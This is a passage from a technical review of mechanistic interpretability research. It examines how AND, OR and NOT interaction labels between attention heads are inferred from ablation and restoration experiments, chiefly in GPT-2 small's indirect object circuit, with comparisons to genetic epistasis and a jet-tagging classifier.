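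| Method | Edges removed | Ablation circuit | Restoration circuit | Combined circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 100 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ACDC | 5,000 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| EAP | 100 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| EAP | 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| EdgePruning | 100 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| EdgePruning | 5,000 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Removing the circuits found by ablation leaves the most performance intact, as expected if those circuits omit OR edges that can still perform the task. The difference is largest for EAP, which finds no OR edges by ablation. Restoration alone achieves most of the improvement, which is also expected because all of an OR gate's edges must be removed to break it, whereas removing one edge is enough to break an AND gate.

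The faithfulness test does the opposite, keeping the circuit and ablating the rest of the model. A faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. Restoration circuits do worst, and combined circuits do about as well as ablation circuits, except with EAP, where the combined circuit is clearly better. Chen and colleagues concede in the first version that this makes it hard to show an advantage over existing circuits, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical.

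The combined search also gives more consistent results. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits disagreed. For 5,000-edge IOI circuits, ablation circuits disagreed on more edges than combined circuits, by an average of 127 with ACDC, 510 with EdgePruning and 15 with EAP. The three methods rank in the same order on the other two tasks. This supports their explanation that the OR edges ACDC picks depend on the search order and those EdgePruning picks depend on the starting weights, while EAP involves no such choice. The published figures are only differences, so they don't show how much the combined circuits still vary.

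Better completeness and consistency show that restoration finds edges that ablation misses, but they are not evidence that each edge has the right label. Only the removal check tests the labels directly.

### Where the sorting goes wrong

With ACDC and EdgePruning, the sorting rule gives different labels to edges that belong to the same gate. Ablation finds only one edge of a two-sender OR gate and restoration finds both, so one edge is labelled OR and the other ADDER. The edges of an AND gate also get different labels, because restoration finds only one of them. EAP avoids this problem in the ideal case.

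The experimenter chooses the sizes of the two circuits, and these also affect the labels. If the ablation circuit has 100 edges and the restoration circuit has 60, at least 40 edges must be labelled AND, whatever they do in the model. Chen and colleagues tested restoration circuits of 60 to 140 edges against an ablation circuit of 100. When the restoration circuit was much smaller, many ADDER edges were labelled AND, and when it was much larger, many were labelled OR. The best ratios of ablation edges to restoration edges were between 1.03 and 1.12, so Chen and colleagues use circuits of about equal size.

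Two circuits with the same number of edges always give equal numbers of AND and OR edges, because one class contains the edges found only in the first circuit and the other contains those found only in the second. In that case, the balance between AND and OR is not evidence about the model.

The share of ADDER edges depends on the search method. In IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, EdgePruning yields 2,833 ADDER edges, while with ACDC the three classes have 1,477, 1,480 and 2,043 edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the methods score edges. ACDC keeps any edge that scores above a threshold, but EdgePruning favors edges with a large individual effect. In an AND gate with two senders, each edge is assigned only half of the gate's effect, so EdgePruning is more likely to drop it.

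The rule also has no NOT gate, and KL divergence hides suppression. In an ideal NOT pair, sender B suppresses sender A. Ablating B changes the output, but restoring B without A does nothing, so the rule labels B's edge AND. A's edge has an effect in both tests, so the rule labels it ADDER, unless B cancels nearly all of A's contribution, in which case the label is OR. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can't recognise an XOR gate, which is on when exactly one of its inputs is on. Changing either input changes the output in both runs, so the rule labels both edges ADDER even though changing the two together has no effect.

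Some edges get no label. Suppose a receiver works if it has either A₁ and A₂ together or A₃ alone. Ablating any one of the three edges has no effect, and restoring a single edge has an effect only if that edge is A₃. If the search tests each edge with the others unchanged, A₁ and A₂ appear in neither circuit. The three gates cover every edge in the two circuits by construction, as Chen and colleagues argue, but they don't cover edges that both searches miss.

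Even a correct edge label doesn't show which other edges belong to the same gate. Four AND edges into the same receiver could form one gate with four inputs or two gates with two inputs each. Each label also applies to only one receiver. A head can have an AND edge to one component and an OR edge to another, so edge labels don't determine how two heads jointly affect the output.

Later papers with overlapping authors apply the sorting to larger models. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose which parts of Zephyr-7B-beta and LLaMA2-7B to retrain so that the model loses harmful knowledge but keeps other abilities. It converts the circuits into logical formulas, which cannot express an ADDER, so it treats ADDER edges as OR in the circuit to be removed and as AND in the circuit to be kept. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracks circuits in Mistral-7B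 and LLaMA3-8B during fine-tuning. The important components shift, more so in attention than in MLPs, so labels from before fine-tuning may no longer be valid afterwards.

### One interaction total for each head

Vaidyanathan and colleagues make the comparison for whole heads and measure the gap between the two results. They take their terms from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. For a head M, the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the damage from ablating M in the clean run, using its output on the corrupted prompt as the replacement. The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from restoring M in the corrupted run. The two differ by an interaction effect (INT):

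NIE = PIE + INT

INT = clean score − score with M ablated − score with M restored + corrupted score

The last line is the formula for I with the sign reversed and the second head replaced by everything that carries information past M (the residual stream and the other heads in M's layer). A negative INT therefore means superadditive damage, as in an OR, and a positive INT means subadditive damage, as in an AND.

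Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculate all three quantities for GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt keeps the template of the clean one but has three unrelated names. The results for six heads, in units of logit difference, are:

| Head | Group | Restoration (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Ablation (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
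| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.361 | 0.002 | −0.359 |

Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run adds 2.575 to the logit difference, the largest effect of the 144 heads. Ablating it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294 (2.575 − 2.281), about a ninth as much, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. By that measure it ranks twelfth. Head 9.6 is a more extreme case, since restoring it and ablating it both raise the logit difference. Head 5.5 has the opposite pattern to head 9.9. Restoring it in the corrupted run adds almost nothing, but ablating it in the clean run lowers the logit difference substantially.

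Choosing heads by either score alone leaves out part of the circuit. All nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads rank in the top 26 under ablation, but only one of them, head 5.5, does so under restoration, at rank 19. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank higher under restoration (4th to 12th) than under ablation (15th to 128th).

The disagreement varies widely between tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure it by the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of all heads, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

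| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias, one pronoun changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
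| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In GPT-2 small, the rankings agree best when the two prompts are very similar, because such prompts leave little room for an interaction to appear. A high correlation therefore doesn't mean the heads work independently. Both IOI rows for GPT-2 small cover the same task, but with swapped names, ablation would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including 5.5, which ranks second with unrelated names.

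### Why the total cannot name the partner

Two models can have identical scores for every head and still pair the heads differently. Suppose two models each have four heads, A, B, C and D, and each head is either working (1) or ablated (0). The first model's score is A·B + C·D, and the second's is A·C + B·D. A's partner is B in the first model and C in the second. Both models score 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In both, ablating any single head on the clean prompt lowers the score by 1, and restoring any single head on the corrupted prompt leaves it at 0, so every head has an INT of 1. Only a joint ablation distinguishes the two models. Ablating A and B together lowers the score by 1 in the first model, so I(A,B) = −1, and by 2 in the second, so I(A,B) = 0.

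A head's total can also be close to zero because its interactions cancel out. Head 11.2 has an INT of 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, yet its interaction with the three name movers together is 0.60. A positive INT suggests an AND but doesn't guarantee one. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have a positive INT, but only 5.5 has subadditive damage when paired with the S-inhibition head 8.6. Heads 10.7 and 8.6 are the NOT pair from the previous section.

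The missing partner also need not be an attention head. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, it is the vector for "Peace", which comes directly from the text. The total also misses some partners that are heads. In the earlier example where A feeds B and only B writes to the output, ablating either head loses as much as restoring it gains, so both totals are zero even though I(A,B) = −1.

Dormant backup heads are a further problem because both of their scores are zero. They have no useful clean output to restore and no effect when ablated. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a backup head as one input of an OR gate, but both inputs of an ideal OR are active in the clean run. The main head's total shows that something can replace it, but finding the replacement requires ablating the main head and then testing the others.

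Single-head scores can still help decide which pairs to test. Testing only pairs among 26 heads reduces the number of joint ablations from 10,296 to 325. The selection should include heads that score highly under either ablation or restoration, since choosing by INT alone would exclude head 11.2. It would still miss a dormant backup head unless the experimenter also repeated the single-head tests with the main heads ablated.

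## What do the labels show in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit?

GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit is a good test of the labels because Wang and colleagues had already described what its heads do. Their description predicts an AND between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repeated name, an OR between the name movers and their backups, and a NOT between the negative name movers and the heads that support the right answer. Nearly all the measured interactions have the predicted signs, but few individual pairs come close to an ideal gate. The clearest results come from ablating whole groups of heads.

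### AND: detecting the repeated name and acting on it

The S-inhibition heads rely on the duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads to signal that "John" is repeated. Without an S-inhibition head, some of that signal has no effect on the output, so ablating the earlier heads should do less damage.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine earlier heads, with the same prompts and ablation method as in their single-head tests. Every interaction is negative:

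| Earlier head | Damage alone | I with 7.3 | I with 7.9 | I with 8.6 | I with 8.10 | Sum of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (duplicate-token) | 0.181 | −0.012 | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.036 | −0.147 |
| 0.10 (duplicate-token) | 0.172 | −0.043 | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.027 | −0.181 |
| 3.0 (duplicate-token) | 0.544 | −0.064 | −0.099 | −0.167 | −0.116 | −0.446 |
| 2.2 (previous-token) | 0.059 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.013 | −0.060 |
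| 4.11 (previous-token) | 0.451 | −0.037 | −0.127 | −0.252 | −0.079 | −0.495 |
| 5.5 (induction) | 1.082 | −0.067 | −0.240 | −0.503 | −0.203 | −1.013 |
| 5.8 (induction) | 0.106 | −0.046 | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.018 | −0.223 |
| 5.9 (induction) | 0.380 | −0.023 | −0.099 | −0.162 | −0.118 | −0.402 |
| 6.9 (induction) | 0.443 | −0.025 | −0.131 | −0.295 | −0.069 | −0.520 |

The largest interaction is between induction head 5.5 and S-inhibition head 8.6. Ablating 5.5 lowers the logit difference by 1.08 in the intact model but by only 0.58 without 8.6.

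Even this pair does not qualify as AND under the classification rule, because the interaction is only 46% of the smaller single damage. With a tolerance of 0.18 (5% of the intact score of 3.56), only two of the 36 pairs qualify: 8.6 with 6.9 (67%) and 8.6 with 4.11 (56%). At least 29 pairs count as additive because their interactions are too small to matter. Dropping the tolerance would add only three AND pairs.

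The sums in the last column suggest that each pair looks weak because the other three S-inhibition heads still use the earlier head's output. For eight of the nine earlier heads, the four interactions add up to between 81% and 117% of the head's own damage. If interactions added, ablating all four S-inhibition heads would remove roughly the whole effect of each of these eight heads, as in an AND between that head and the S-inhibition group. The exception is 5.8, whose interactions add up to about twice its damage. Checking whether the interactions do add would require ablating the four S-inhibition heads together.

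### Does the result depend on which other heads are working?

Aghilar and colleagues also measured how heads interact when other heads are switched off. They chose ten heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and heads 5.5, 3.0 and 4.11. They ran the model with each of the 1,024 subsets of these heads working, and replaced the outputs of the rest of the ten with averages over sentences with unrelated names. They used 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five different samples of prompts.

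For any pair, this gives 256 interactions, one for each combination of the other eight heads. The ordinary I(A,B) is the one with all eight working. Aghilar and colleagues keep two numbers for each pair, the largest synergy and the largest redundancy in any of the 256 settings. They then average these extremes over similar pairs and over the five samples. Their synergy is subadditive damage, so in terms of I their results are:

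| Heads | Pairs | Lowest I in any setting | Highest I in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | −0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | −0.266 | 0.000 |
| Previous-token and S-inhibition | 4 | −0.132 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | −0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 3 | −0.272 | 0.165 |

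The strongest synergy, between the induction head and the S-inhibition heads, is therefore the most strongly subadditive damage, so the two studies agree. Their effect sizes are not comparable, though, because −0.383 is an average of four extremes, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues' ordinary interactions for the same four pairs average −0.253.

The near-zero values in the last column are stronger evidence than the size of the synergy. For the 12 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head, the interaction hardly rises above zero in any of the 256 settings. The sign of the interaction therefore doesn't depend on which of the other eight heads are working, unlike the sign for pairs of name movers.

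Aghilar and colleagues' claim that 5.5 and 7.3 are the most synergistic pair conflicts with these averages. Synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.193 for that pair, but by an average of 0.380 over the four pairs of 5.5 with an S-inhibition head, so the difference must be larger for at least one of the other three. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, 5.5 and 7.3 have the weakest interaction of the four pairs.

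### OR: heads that can replace each other

Induction head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0 both signal that "John" has occurred before, so each might substitute for the other. If so, their interaction should be positive, and Aghilar and colleagues found that it is never negative and reaches 0.226. But that is small compared with the damage from ablating either head alone, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues report as 1.08 and 0.54. It would be about an eighth of the damage from ablating both, so the two heads' contributions are mostly additive. When Aghilar and colleagues extended their analysis to 26 heads, the 12 pairs of an induction head and a duplicate-token head showed interactions of both signs, with average extremes of −0.198 and 0.244.

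The backup name movers are more obvious candidates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each of them in the intact model, then again with all three name movers also ablated. The difference in damage between the two cases is that backup head's interaction with the three name movers, which are treated as one component.

| Backup head | What it does | Damage, name movers intact | Damage, name movers ablated | I |
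|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" and writes in its favor | −0.359 | 0.237 | 0.596 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names and writes both | 0.052 | 0.312 | 0.260 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | 0.097 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names and writes both | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes against it | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.028 |
| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
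| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | 0.009 |
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |

Head 10.2 behaves most like a spare, because the damage from removing it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are gone. The damage barely changes for three of the four heads that resemble name movers. With a tolerance of 0.18, six of the eight backups are additive with the name movers. Head 11.2 is the mixed case described earlier.

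That leaves 10.2 as the only possible OR, and it is borderline. Its interaction exceeds half the joint damage only if ablating the three name movers by themselves causes a drop of less than about 0.21. The 5% drop that Wang and colleagues found, about 0.18, would just meet this condition, but the 0.28 drop that Gong and colleagues measured would not. Aghilar and colleagues' extended analysis can't settle the question because its 26 heads, which differ slightly from Wang and colleagues' circuit, don't include 10.2.

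A head can qualify as a "backup" without forming an OR pair. Wang and colleagues tested for backups only after ablating the name movers, so a head could pass even if it had contributed just as much before. Head 9.7, for instance, matters almost equally with and without the name movers. Their test also counted only the direct route to the output, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measure of damage includes how later heads respond. Finally, when seven other backups are still working, losing one may not matter much even if it has taken over some of the name movers' function.

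Ablating all the backups together avoids this last problem. *Mechanistic Tomography* compares the three name movers, the eight backups and the two negative name movers as groups. On one sentence template, ablating the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.463 and ablating the backups lowers it by 0.350. Ablating both groups lowers it by 1.869, so I is about 1.06. This is 56% of the joint damage, which is enough to label the two groups OR.

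The backups' separate interactions in the table also add up to 1.06. The close match may be partly luck, because the prompts and replacement values differ and separate interactions need not add. Still, head 11.2 supplies more than half of that sum, so a group-level OR may come partly from a head that switches from harming the task to helping it, not only from spare heads taking over.

### NOT: suppression that needs something to suppress

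Ablating the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 individually raises the logit difference by 1.249 and 0.828. Their interactions with the S-inhibition heads are all positive in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements:

| S-inhibition head | I with 10.7 | I with 11.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 0.173 | 0.112 |
| 7.9 | 0.366 | 0.249 |
| 8.6 | 0.630 | 0.420 |
| 8.10 | 0.447 | 0.220 |

Removing head 8.6 halves the harm that 10.7 does. It also halves the harm that 11.10 does, from −0.83 to −0.41. Only these two of the eight pairs qualify as NOT, both narrowly. In Aghilar and colleagues' extended analysis, the same combination of groups shows strong redundancy, which is also a positive I.

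The S-inhibition heads don't write the right name themselves, so it isn't obvious what the negative heads suppress. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain this by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. They find that its main job has three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends back to the earlier appearance of that word.
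3. It writes to the output so that the word's logit falls.

Given "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", and 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit. Without 8.6, the name movers attend less selectively to "Mary" and predict it less strongly, so 10.7 has less to suppress. Heads 8.6 and 10.7 can therefore form a NOT pair even though the name movers come between them.

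McDougall and colleagues support this explanation with evidence from the head's weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For 96%, a query built from the prediction of a token matches that token better than any other. When they removed everything the head does except these two behaviours, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained, measured by KL divergence. The test used web text rather than IOI prompts, so these figures describe the head in general.

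Copy suppression also explains why a model would contain heads that oppose the right answer. Head 10.7 lowers the model's loss on ordinary text because the words it suppresses are often wrong. In an IOI sentence, the word it suppresses is the right answer. Its negative damage therefore describes its effect on this task's score and doesn't mean the head is harmful in general.

### The largest interaction between groups

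If copy suppression is the mechanism, the negative heads should interact most directly with the name movers. *Mechanistic Tomography* tests this by ablating groups of heads, using 128 pairs of names in eight conditions (four sentence frames, each with two orders of the names). It replaces the heads' outputs with either the template's average or zero.

| Groups | I, average ablation | I, zero ablation |
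|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The order is the same in all eight conditions with both kinds of ablation. With average ablation, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.30, and removing the negative heads raises it by 2.27. If these effects were independent, removing both groups would raise it by 1.97, but it rises by only 0.14. The interaction is this gap of 1.83, which is 81% of the rise from removing the negative heads alone, so the groups form a much clearer NOT than any single pair of heads.

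Group size doesn't explain the difference between the top two rows. There are 24 possible pairs of a name mover and a backup but only six of a name mover and a negative head. Under average ablation, the average interaction per pair is nearly seven times as large with the negative heads as with the backups, though the six pairs may not all interact equally.

A further experiment tests whether the interactions help predict the effect of ablating 240 other combinations of these heads, using one template with 256 pairs of names. A model that adds up separate effects for the three groups predicts the change in logit difference with an average error of 0.386. Adding an interaction between name movers and backups reduces the error only to 0.377, but adding one between name movers and negative heads reduces it to 0.259. The backup interaction is large when whole groups are missing, but many of the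 tested combinations remove only part of a group. These results rank the three pairwise interactions between groups, but none of them captures the three-way interaction that remains.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating a single negative head, 10.7, after the three name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.27, so the head helps once the name movers are ablated. The pair is unclassified because the interaction, 1.52, exceeds the head's original harm of 1.25 by more than the tolerance. Copy suppression could produce this reversal, since suppressing the predicted name improves the score if the remaining heads favor "John".

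### Why negative heads can look like backups

When the name movers are missing, the negative heads suppress "Mary" less, which makes up for part of the loss. Backup heads compensate by writing "Mary" more. Both responses give a positive interaction with the name movers, although McDougall and colleagues find that the heads change their attention in opposite directions:

| Heads | Attention to "Mary" without the name movers | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
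|---|---|---|
| Negative name movers | Falls | Lowers its logit |
| Backup name movers | Rises | Raises its logit |

McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. This figure is not directly comparable with the group ablations, in which the negative heads have a larger interaction than the backups. The 39% is a share of the compensation from all later heads, and it counts only what they write directly to the output. The group interaction includes indirect effects and covers only the heads in the named groups.

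The mechanism behind the backup heads is less clear. McDougall and colleagues tested whether they also respond to the name movers' prediction of "Mary", but with the opposite effect on their attention. The researchers edited the later heads' input to remove the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary". Most backup heads' contributions hardly changed, so these heads must respond mainly to other information. Even for the negative heads, the predicted name explained only part of the response.

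The negative heads can also replace each other. McDougall and colleagues found that on web text, when head 10.7 is missing, the word it would have suppressed remains strongly predicted, and head 11.10 often suppresses it instead. In the IOI task, two heads that replace each other this way would have a negative interaction, because both lower the right answer's score.

### A circuit with unusually distinct jobs

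The IOI circuit divides the task among groups of heads with different functions, and within most groups the interactions have consistent signs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues caution that other circuits may not be as modular. If the same components do several jobs, their interaction mixes several relationships, and we can't infer any one of them from its sign.

According to an earlier description of the greater-than circuit, most of the early MLPs rely on those before them, which predicts negative interactions. The measured interactions between MLP 0 and MLPs 1, 2 and 3 are negative, ranging from −0.286 to −0.391. But MLP 2 has positive interactions with MLP 1 (0.216) and MLP 3 (0.134), so it depends on MLP 0 and partly overlaps with MLPs 1 and 3. Ablating MLP 1 alone causes damage of 0.374, ablating MLP 2 alone causes 0.517, and ablating both causes 1.107. Their interaction is only a fifth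 of the joint damage, so the pair is a mixture of OR and additive.

The IOI heads were also easier to interpret because Wang and colleagues had already ablated groups of them and studied their attention. In a less familiar circuit, a positive interaction like that between 10.7 and 8.6 would show that one head's effect depends on the other, but not that the mechanism is copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in other models. Two of the three most negative IOI heads in GPT-2 medium pass the same test of the weights, and there are weaker examples in the Pythia models. This suggests the mechanism is not unique to GPT-2 small, but it doesn't establish that the same pairs of groups interact in those models.

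The labels in GPT-2 small describe averages over prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the effect of restoring the head has a standard deviation across prompts that is larger than its average. A pair may therefore behave like an AND on some prompts and not on others, even when the interval for its average interaction is narrow.

The 26 heads don't account for the whole model either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. Ablating all 144 heads therefore lowers the logit difference less (3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (4.75), and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is −2.52, five times as large as the strongest AND-like interaction between two heads in the circuit.

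## Does AND mean serial computation and OR parallel computation?

AND and OR describe how the score responds to ablation, but researchers often want to know how the heads are connected. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures can appear in real transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when components such as backup heads work in parallel. In the simplest cases, these connections do produce those labels. But researchers can't reliably infer the connections from the labels, because parallel heads can also produce an AND and connected heads can produce an OR.

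### From the wiring to the label

Take a chain in which head A passes information to a later head B. Suppose A also adds d to the score by routes that avoid B, while B adds s when A works and u when A is gone. If these contributions simply add, the scores are d + s for the intact model, u without A, d without B and 0 without either. Then

I(A,B) = u + d − (d + s) − 0 = u − s

The interaction is therefore the change in B's contribution when A is removed. If B depends completely on A and A acts only through B, d and u are both 0 and the pair is an ideal AND. The 36 negative interactions between S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect the repeated name fit a partial version of this, with u between 0 and s.

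The sign is negative only if A makes B more helpful. In the NOT pair of heads 8.6 and 10.7, the earlier head makes the later one more harmful, so u − s is positive even though the influence runs forward through the layers, as in an AND. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only some of the relationships in the IOI circuit fit the AND/OR picture.

Khemais gives a mathematical reason to expect no simple rule for the interaction's sign. For small changes, the interaction between components in two layers depends on how removing the earlier one changes the later one's input, and on how sensitive the later one is to that change. Neither can be calculated from the two single damages. One candidate rule is that the interaction has the same sign as the sum of the single damages. This held for two of the three pairs that Khemais measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct but failed for the third, where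 both single damages were positive and the interaction was −0.117.

If two separate routes are each sufficient alone, the score is 1 unless both are missing, so I = 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = +1, an ideal OR. But parallel routes don't produce an OR by themselves, because heads add their outputs to the residual stream. Two heads that each add 1 to the logit difference add 2 together, so the pair is additive. An OR also needs something that limits the total, such as a neuron that responds to one signal as strongly as to two, or a backup that stays inactive while the main head works.

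### How geneticists order genes

Geneticists have a much older version of this experiment. They disable two genes separately and together, and compare the resulting organisms. If the double mutant looks like one of the single mutants, that gene's mutation masks the other's, which geneticists call epistasis. *The combination of the functionalities of feedback circuits*, a paper on models of gene networks, gives two rules for inferring the order of the genes:

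- If both single mutants are abnormal under the same condition, the masking gene is upstream and activates the other.
- If they are abnormal under opposite conditions, the masking gene is downstream and the other represses it.

The first rule applies, for example, when one gene makes a colorless substance and a second turns it into pigment. Without the second gene, the colorless substance builds up. Without the first gene, or without both, there is neither substance nor pigment, so the upstream gene masks the downstream one. The second rule applies, for example, when a signal switches on gene X, which represses gene Y, which produces a trait. Without X, the trait appears even when the signal is present. Without Y, or without both, the trait never appears, so the downstream gene, Y, masks X.

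These inferences hold only under strict conditions. The experimenter must know whether the signal is present without relying on the trait. Each mutation must disable its gene completely, the signal and the genes must be either fully on or fully off, and the genes must lie on a single pathway. *Quantitative Epistasis Analysis and Pathway Inference from Genetic Interaction Data* (Phenix, Morin and colleagues, 2011) develops a quantitative model for pathways that respond to an external signal, with new rules for ordering the genes.

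Attention heads don't meet these conditions. The genetic rules require single mutants that look different from each other, but in an ideal AND pair every ablation gives the same score, so neither head masks the other. Transformers also lack single pathways because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the residual stream carries information around every component.

The second problem is that the inferred order can be backwards. In an ideal NOT pair, ablating the suppressed head A lowers the score, ablating the suppressor B raises it, and ablating both has the same effect as ablating A alone. The second genetic rule would place A downstream of B. But in copy suppression A comes first, because B reads a prediction that A helped produce and then lowers it. The rule fails because A affects the output both directly and through B.

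### AND without a chain

Two heads can form an AND without either one reading from the other, as long as a later component needs both outputs. The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit of Heimersheim and Nanda has this structure. A head's copy of "Nobel" and the vector for "Peace" reach a neuron independently.

More generally, let two parallel heads contribute a and b to the input of a later component, and let f give the score for each total input. Then

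I(A,B) = f(a) + f(b) − f(a + b) − f(0)

If f is a straight line, the interaction is zero. If f stays low until the input passes a threshold, the interaction is negative, as in an AND. If f levels off, the interaction is positive, as in an OR. In the toy transformer of Chen and colleagues, the AND and OR versions have identical heads and connections. The label depends entirely on the final unit, which has a threshold in the AND version and levels off in the OR version.

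Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a related result for the interaction between one head and everything that bypasses it. The interaction depends on how much the two signals change between the clean and corrupted prompts, and on how curved the later computation is over that range. If it is linear there, the interaction is zero.

The toy model's two heads are in the same layer, so neither can use the other's output in a single forward pass. The same is true of 792 of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, so these pairs can't form a chain, whatever their interaction.

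An AND pattern can suggest a serial chain even between heads in the same layer, which cannot read each other's output. A 2026 forum post gives an example. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat received a list of four fruits, followed by three of the four, and had to name the missing one. The corrupted prompt changed one fruit so that a different fruit was missing. The logit difference between the two answers was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one. Restoring either head 4 or head 9 of layer 12 recovered 17.2% of that gap. Restoring both recovered 74.8%, nearly as much as restoring all 16 heads in the layer (79.9%).

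Restoring both heads together gains 40.4 percentage points more than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone, which is how an AND behaves under restoration. Both heads are in layer 12, so restoring head 9 doesn't change head 4's output. This conflicts with the author's view that the result is consistent with sequential composition, in which head 9 works out the structure of the list and head 4 uses it to find the missing fruit. A later component must combine the two heads' outputs, and the earliest candidate is the layer 12 MLP, which runs after the heads.

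The post's other results fit that explanation. Head 4 gives about half its attention to the fruit names, while head 9 attends almost entirely to the digits in the list and the word "Man" at the start. The two heads may therefore supply different information to a later component. However, a threshold in the later layers could also explain the excess, even if both heads supplied the same information. The evidence comes from one pair of prompts, and the AND applies only to the corrupted run. On the clean prompt, removing all 16 heads left 92.6% of the logit difference.

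### Paths and interactions in a jet classifier

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* provides a rare chance to compare interactions with measured connections, because it tests the same six heads both ways. The classifier has 16 heads in four layers, and it separates jets produced by top quarks from jets produced by lighter quarks and gluons. For each pair in different layers, the study puts the earlier head's clean output into a corrupted run and measures how far the later head's output moves. Its pairwise ablations score the model by the logit difference between the two kinds of jet. Eleven of the 15 pairs are in different layers:

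| Earlier head | Later head | Movement in later head's output | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.454 | −0.309 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.404 | −0.441 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.351 | −0.332 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.189 | −0.307 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.900 | −0.177 |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.858 | −0.041 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.855 | −0.049 |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.850 | 0.020 |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 0.754 | −0.024 |
| 1.0 | 3.3 | 0.752 | −0.131 |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 0.683 | 0.002 |

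The four strongest connections all start at head 0.1, and they have the four most negative interactions. This somewhat supports the serial reading of AND. The Spearman correlation between connection strength and how negative the interaction is comes to 0.84, but it falls to 0.46 without the pairs that include head 0.1.

The remaining seven pairs are close to additive despite their measured connections. For example, restoring head 0.2 changes the output of head 1.3 by 0.850, but their interaction is only 0.020. This may be because the path measure counts every change in the later head's output, including changes that don't affect the classification. The path measurements also come from corrupted jets, whereas the ablations use normal ones.

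The largest interactions are between heads in the same layer, which cannot form a chain. The single damages in this table follow from the sums that the study reports:

| Heads | Damage, first head | Damage, second head | Damage, both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 |
| 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 | −1.50 |
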